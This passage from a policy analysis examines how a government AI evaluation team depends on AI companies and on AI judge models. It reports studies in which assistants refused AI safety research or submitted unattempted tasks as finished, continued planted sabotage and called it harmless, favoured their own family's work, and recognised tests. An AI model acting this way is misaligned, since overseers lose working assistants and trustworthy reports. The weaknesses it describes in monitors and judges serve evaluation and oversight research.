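The money supports about 60 research projects in eight countries, so AISI could keep testing models if every company withdrew its funding. I see more risk for the grant holders, who include some of the people best placed to criticise the companies. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, so clear conflict-of-interest rules are important when it considers research on that company's models.

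The companies also sell to the government. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reported in 2025 that civil servants also had a tool called Redbox, which ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If AISI found a serious fault in one of these companies' models, the finding might embarrass colleagues who had bought the model. Google DeepMind's memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest over future purchases. The other three memoranda have only a brief clause on procurement.

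People also move between government and the companies. In 2026, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that also backs the Alignment Project. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford then resigned from ARIA, and Byrne, who chairs another committee, asked if the government would review its rules on such moves.

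None of this shows that a company has influenced an AISI result. Clifford's case concerned a different public body, and AISI has published findings that embarrassed its partners. In the US, the recent pressure on CAISI to publish less came from the White House. But outsiders would struggle to detect company influence on AISI when the government won't disclose which models it has tested. After each model release, AISI could publish the dates it requested and received the model, and any changes the developer requested to the report. Companies might share less if they knew their refusals would become public, but Parliament could check these records for signs of influence.

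### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | A fault or dispute at one company | A government order that covers all of them | Validating each tool on several models |
| Open-weight models on public computers | Withdrawal of tools, and leakage | Early access to closed models | Weaker tools, engineers and computing |
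| Binding contracts | Sudden changes and misuse of test content | Government orders | Money and negotiating time |
| Legal powers of access | Refusals by companies | Another government's orders, and the supply of tools | Legislation and enforcement staff |

A British team with one tool from Anthropic and one from OpenAI could have had trouble with both in the same month, because the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. If two suppliers were each unavailable for 19 days a year for unrelated reasons, both would be unavailable at once for only about one day a year, but here the same government was behind both actions. A supplier outside the US would help more than a second American one. Britain already has a memorandum with Cohere, though a team would have to establish whether Cohere's models were good enough for the work.

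A company can't withdraw an open-weight model once a government has a copy. The model also stays the same until staff change it, so the marks it gives as a judge in March and September remain comparable. If it runs on public computers, the test content stays there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and needs at least 11 processors with 96 gigabytes of memory each. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has thousands of processors, but the team would share them with other researchers and need engineers to keep the service running.

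The larger drawback of using an open-weight model is lower capability. When AISI and CAISI assessed the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. How much this matters depends on the task. An open-weight model may be good enough to spot refusals, which are fairly obvious, but struggle to recognise a new form of cheating by a stronger model. Suppose switching to an open-weight model cut a scanner's recall from 90% to 75% and raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts with 100 faults, staff would spend 178 hours reading flagged transcripts instead of 98, and the scanner would miss 25 faults instead of 10.

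Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which worries some politicians. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued that Britain shouldn't rely on them and that the institute could lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister emphasised investment in companies and chips, through a £500 million sovereign AI fund and £1.1 billion for hardware. British chips might give Britain more leverage in a dispute, but they can't replace a withdrawn judge model unless the team has another model to run on them. A cheap British model would probably lag further behind the frontier, though it might be good enough for simple judging.

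A contract could require a company to give 60 days' notice before it retires a model, delete the team's prompts by a fixed date and never train on them. It could also specify which filters the company will lift. These terms would fill most of the gaps in the memoranda, but no contract could have kept Fable 5 running despite an export-control order. A small public body may also find it hard to get better terms than much larger customers.

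A team with a legal right of access, such as the EU's AI Office, doesn't have to stay on good terms with a company to test its models. This is the best remedy for weak bargaining power. The right is limited when a company keeps a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 outside the US. A company might also face a European demand for access and an American order forbidding it. The right to test a model also doesn't include a right to use it as a judge or coding agent.

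### The case for close contact

Developers and evaluators both argue that nobody can test a frontier model well without working closely with its developer. Elicitation often depends on access and advice that only the developer can give, and fuller access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have helped AISI look for cheating. Close contact also gets faults fixed. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), one of AISI's computer scientists says that companies try to fix the problems AISI finds and then report back.

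Joint research can also produce better methods. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced a partnership in which Google DeepMind shares data with AISI and the two work together on monitoring models' reasoning. AISI would struggle to do that work with only an ordinary customer's access.

The argument is convincing for technical contact, but grants, government contracts and job offers don't help anyone find out what a model can do. Technical contact can also be limited. AISI already writes down its method and the form of its expected claims before a model arrives, which makes it harder for a friendly engineer to talk the team out of a result later. The developer could still check a draft for factual errors, while people who don't depend on that company for tools or joint papers decide the conclusions.

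## Relying on the tested models' judgement

A team that ran all its tools on its own computers would no longer depend on a supplier, but it would still depend on what its AI models detect and report. Judgement reliance means a team's conclusions depend on the judgement of models from the same family as the model under test, or models that learned in similar ways. A family is a line of models from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude.

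A Claude model that judges a new Claude model's transcripts may fail to report cheating for several reasons. The two models may share a blind spot, so that neither treats a certain shortcut as cheating. The judge may notice the shortcut but excuse it, because models tend to favour their own work and that of related models, which researchers call self-preference. It may skip some transcripts because it objects to the task. It may also sabotage the task by deliberately doing it badly while appearing to cooperate.

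The remedy depends on the cause. Switching to a judge from another family should reduce self-preference, but the new judge may have the same blind spot. An open refusal is easy to handle, because the team can give the job to another model. Sabotage would be the hardest to find, since the model would be trying to hide it.

### How much judges favour their own work

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured self-preference with criteria that an ordinary program can check, so each verdict could be marked right or wrong. In one experiment, models wrote solutions to programming problems from LiveCodeBench and then judged whether each solution would pass particular tests. For each judge, the researchers divided the rate at which it passed its own failing code by the rate at which it passed failing code from unrelated models.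 A ratio of 1 means the judge was equally lenient with both.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge in the study, but it was 20 times as likely to pass failing code if it had written the code itself. It presumably didn't notice the bugs when it wrote the code, and it may well miss them again when it marks the same code. This may explain much more of the gap than favouritism does, and instructions to be impartial wouldn't help GPT-5 find the bugs it misses.

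The effect was weaker on other tests. When models had to follow simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, self-preference was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, it shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly stricter with itself than with others. Among older models, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, two earlier Claude models hardly did, and a small Llama model marked itself down. A team therefore has to measure the bias of the judge it uses.

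Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop a judge model from preferring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. When the researchers told judges which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly.

Model judges can also favour answers from their own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons, with no model judging its own. Simply checking whether the Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to other families' made it look far more biased than it was, because Qwen's answers really were the best in the study. The same check made the Yi judge look fair, because Yi's weaker answers offset its bias.

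The researchers corrected for this by comparing different judges on the same family's answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available credit, while the other three judges gave them 42.1% on average. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. If a government compared two models whose true win rates were three points apart, a judge related to the weaker model could rank it higher.

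Familiarity may partly explain the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They found this text easier to predict, and adjusting for that reduced the measured preference by 61%, though this doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. Separately, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55% of cases. Running each comparison in both orders can reveal this problem, but it doubles the number of judgements.

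Self-preference can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the test. A judge will overstate the danger if it gives too much credit for hacking skill, and understate it if it marks cheating or a harmful answer as acceptable.

### When several judges miss the same fault

Using several judges helps less when they share a blind spot. If each judge misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, three judges together miss only 0.1%. But if half of each judge's misses come from a blind spot that all the judges share, together they miss at least 5% of faults, however many judges the team adds.

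| Number of judges | Faults missed by all, independent misses | Faults missed by all, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts with 100 faults, three independent judges would probably catch every fault between them, while three judges that share the blind spot would miss about five.

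Recent measurements are closer to the right-hand column. In the example, the correlation between two judges' misses is about 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models judged which response was better in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a public test with reference answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

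Drawing these three judges from three companies, as a careful team would, didn't help much. In a larger group of six frontier judges, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the result, and the experiment didn't identify the cause of the correlation.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is:

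n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By the formula, three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6.

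All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Some of their unanimous errors may be defensible readings that most people in the survey didn't share. Still, the panel did no better than its best member, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

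Shared errors can also make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, the team has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote as separate evidence could produce a statistically significant result in up to 28% of comparisons where counting each pair once did not. A government that plans to announce that one model is safer than another should count each pair once.

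Another problem arises when the tested model is better than the judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. The researchers then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of weaker models, which shared some of the judge's mistakes, and lowered the scores of stronger ones, which lost marks whenever they were right and the judge was wrong.

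A new frontier model will often be more capable than the judge, so this effect could hide some of the model's ability on a test of dangerous knowledge. Giving the judge the right answer, as CAISI does for its reviewers, should help.

Excluding the judge from the models being compared isn't enough to prevent bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it.

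Most of this research concerns short answers. Judges that read long agent transcripts may share more of their errors, because they all tend to lose track of material in the middle. They may instead share fewer, because a long transcript has more places to find a clue. A team would have to measure this on its own transcripts.

### Refusals in AISI's first sabotage study

In the first of AISI's two sabotage studies, from November 2025, Souly and colleagues used their modified version of Petri to test Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, working on another model's behaviour or its own. It might have to summarise experiments, choose a monitor, or write training examples that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In every case, the assistant could protect the model's existing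 behaviour by doing the job badly.

AISI found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The purpose of the research affected refusals most. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused far more often when the research would reduce a model's autonomy or change its values than when it would improve a model's mathematics. Removing the prospect that the model itself would be changed or replaced had no overall effect on refusals.

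The models' explanations were often reasonable, for example that a model should be able to report wrongdoing, or that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training without human approval. But an evaluation team can't easily plan its work if its assistant may object to the purpose of a test.

A refusal can also look like finished work. When working alone, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 sometimes used the submission tool without having attempted the task. If the team's software counted submissions, it would record these tasks as done. Two or three rounds of automatic reminders to continue sometimes got the models to do the work.

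Two cases from AISI's own work show that even minor requests can trigger a refusal. In one, Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't help format text describing the study's scenarios. In the other, it wouldn't help edit transcripts so that models being tested would say they were in real use. Sonnet agreed after a researcher wrote a Q&A explaining why the research mattered, but Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

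### The second study and its continuation test

Refusals had almost disappeared in the newest models by April 2026. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in 297 scenarios. The models ran inside the real Claude Code program without human help. None sabotaged the research unprompted, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, although all four sometimes completed only part of a task.

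Even if the 297 scenarios were independent runs, the true rate of sabotage could be as high as 1%. The scenarios share many elements, so they provide weaker evidence than independent runs would.

AISI added a second test to see what a model does when sabotage has already begun. Another model wrote a realistic record of an assistant undermining research. AISI cut the record off at various points and gave it to the tested model as though it were the model's own earlier work. The model could then point out the sabotage or continue it.

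| Model | Cases in which it continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | 0% |

AISI also compared the models' reasoning with what they told the user. In cases where the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, Mythos Preview presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, contradicting its own reasoning. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5–8% of cases. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

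The situation is artificial, but a team could create something like it by accident if one assistant takes over a half-finished evaluation from another and inherits the earlier model's choices. A careful team would ask the second assistant to check those choices before continuing, and would assign someone to read its answer.

### What the sabotage studies leave open

In both studies, human reviewers attributed the sabotage flags to errors by the LLM judge, but they could have missed sabotage that the judge didn't flag. The first study also used a Claude model as the auditor in tests of other Claude models. AISI's conclusion about relying on the tested models' judgement therefore depends partly on the judgement of AI models.

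The tested models may also have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Souly and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use, and also counted how often a model raised the possibility of a test without being asked.

Without prompting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. The figures for the pre-release Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. The models often went on to treat the situation as real, so mentioning a test doesn't show that they believed they were in one. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI couldn't see its reasoning.

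AISI's changes to Petri made the setting more convincing. When Sonnet 4.5 compared runs from the standard version with runs from AISI's version, it judged the standard run more test-like 74% of the time. The sensitive requests still made it easy to suspect a test, but Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if real users make the same requests, since the model would then be just as suspicious in real use.

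Evaluation awareness remained a problem in the second study. All four models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. The pre-release Opus 4.7, the only model that never continued sabotage, also showed notably more unprompted awareness. It might have avoided sabotage because it had better values or because it guessed what AISI was looking for. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (2025) adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests could miss.

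The continuation test has a similar problem. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that such tests could lose their validity if a model recognises that someone else wrote its supposed earlier messages. Kirk and colleagues found little sign of such recognition in the four Claude models, but a later model may be better at it.

Both studies imitate work inside an AI company, so they provide only indirect evidence about a government team. Some of the jobs are the same, such as summarising experiments and choosing monitors, and the refusals at AISI show that one of the problems also occurs in government. But a government's assistant might help produce a finding that delays the release of a related model. Neither study put a model in that position or tested whether a model acting as a judge would cover up a related model's faults. Apart from GPT-5 in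 the first study, every model they tested came from Anthropic.

### Judges from other families and older models

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from another model family. A panel can also help. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five families, deciding by majority vote, was less biased than its members and at least as accurate, though some bias remained.

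Shared blind spots are harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight models were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so their low correlation with the frontier judges is of limited use.

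Suppose a frontier judge with an accuracy of 89% makes 1,000 decisions, of which 110 are wrong. A second judge makes the same decisions, and people read every case on which the two disagree. The measured accuracies and correlations imply roughly these results:

| Method | Cases people read | Errors they find |
|---|---|---|
| Second frontier judge from another company | 114 | 57 |
| Small open-weight judge | 354 | 62 |
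| Random sample, no second judge | 114 | 13 |

The open-weight judge exposes slightly more errors but creates three times as much reading, because most of its disagreements with the first judge are its own mistakes. The second frontier judge is the better choice when staff time is limited. With either pairing, about half of the first judge's errors go unnoticed because both judges agree on the wrong answer.

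When the judges simply voted, the mixed panel of eleven did worse on RewardBench than the three frontier judges from different companies, with 91.5% of its answers right compared with their 93.3%. It did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers safe and unsafe responses, with 71% compared with 68%.

Using an older model as the judge may also help because the team has had longer to learn its weaknesses, and it may be less able to hide sabotage. But it is more likely to mark a correct answer wrong because it doesn't know the answer itself. An older model suits factual checks, such as whether a tool worked, better than judgements about an unfamiliar attack.

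### Planted faults and random human review

A team that plants faults to measure how much a single scanner misses can also check whether several judges share a blind spot, by recording which judges miss each fault. If three judges all miss the same 5% of faults, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 59 planted faults will get past all three. If each judge missed 10% independently, the chance would be only about 6%. A small team could probably prepare 59 faulty transcripts, particularly if it adapted records like the ones AISI generated for its continuation test.

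The planted transcripts should be in the same format and batches as the real ones, or the judges may detect the test. The team should also check which judges fail on the same items, because the average correlation between judges' votes can hide this. In an experiment with artificial errors, Hossain and colleagues found that this average fell from 0.22 to 0.07 even though a subgroup of judges was failing on the same items and the majority verdicts became less reliable.

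The method's weakness is that people can plant only the faults they think of. Faulty transcripts written by a model may also reflect what that model treats as a fault, which other models may share.

Random human review can find faults that nobody anticipated, but it is slow. If the three judges left about 9,000 of the 10,000 transcripts unflagged, someone who read 500 of these would have about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one of the five faults that all three judges missed.

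People miss things too. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* reports that human auditors and the best AI auditor each found planted sabotage in research code only about half the time.

A team could improve its odds by reading more transcripts from the tests that matter most. If a government's main conclusion depends on 200 transcripts from a biological weapons test, one person could read them all in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. The conclusion would then rest on a human reading of the evidence, and the team would rely on the judges mainly for the other tests.

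### Whether checking will get easier or harder

AISI's researchers expect oversight to become harder unless developers and others act to preserve it. For *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities, and identified more than twenty ways current oversight methods could get worse. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), most of those methods work well today. But they depend on features that future models may lack, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game evaluations.

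Written reasoning is the most important of these features. AISI's cheating study showed that it already has gaps, but Taylor and colleagues regard it as the most informative signal available for monitoring. Some new designs would let a model reason in its internal state without producing text. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, and about whether staged opportunities to misbehave, like those in AISI's sabotage studies, provide meaningful evidence.

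Taylor (2026) explains that the forecast's ratings are judgements about the period before AI systems fully automate AI research, not about far more capable systems. In a personal comment, Taylor called present oversight "pretty decent" and wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, but added that today's conditions may be unusually easy.

Judges are improving too, which is a reason for optimism. On RewardBench, a typical small open-weight judge was right 66% of the time, while the three leading frontier judges averaged 92%. The frontier judges' errors were more correlated but far less frequent. These figures imply that two frontier judges were both wrong on about 5% of pairs, compared with 16% for two open-weight judges. Newer Claude models also refuse to help with less of AISI's research, which makes them more useful as assistants.

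On the safety-related pairs, however, the same calculation gives 21% for two frontier judges and 19% for two open-weight ones. With only 300 pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance, and people often disagree about which response is safer. Still, the better judges did not clearly share fewer errors on the subject closest to a government team's work.

The optimistic argument also holds only if judges improve at least as fast as the models they check. Before a release, the best judge available to a team is usually an older model, which may not understand everything the new one does. The team could ask the developer for permission to use the new model as a judge, but the model would then be judging itself.

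A team could measure the trend by running each new judge on the team's existing planted faults and on fresh ones taken from confirmed misbehaviour by the newest models. If the new judge found more of the old faults but fewer of the fresh ones, the models under test would be improving faster than the team's ability to check them.
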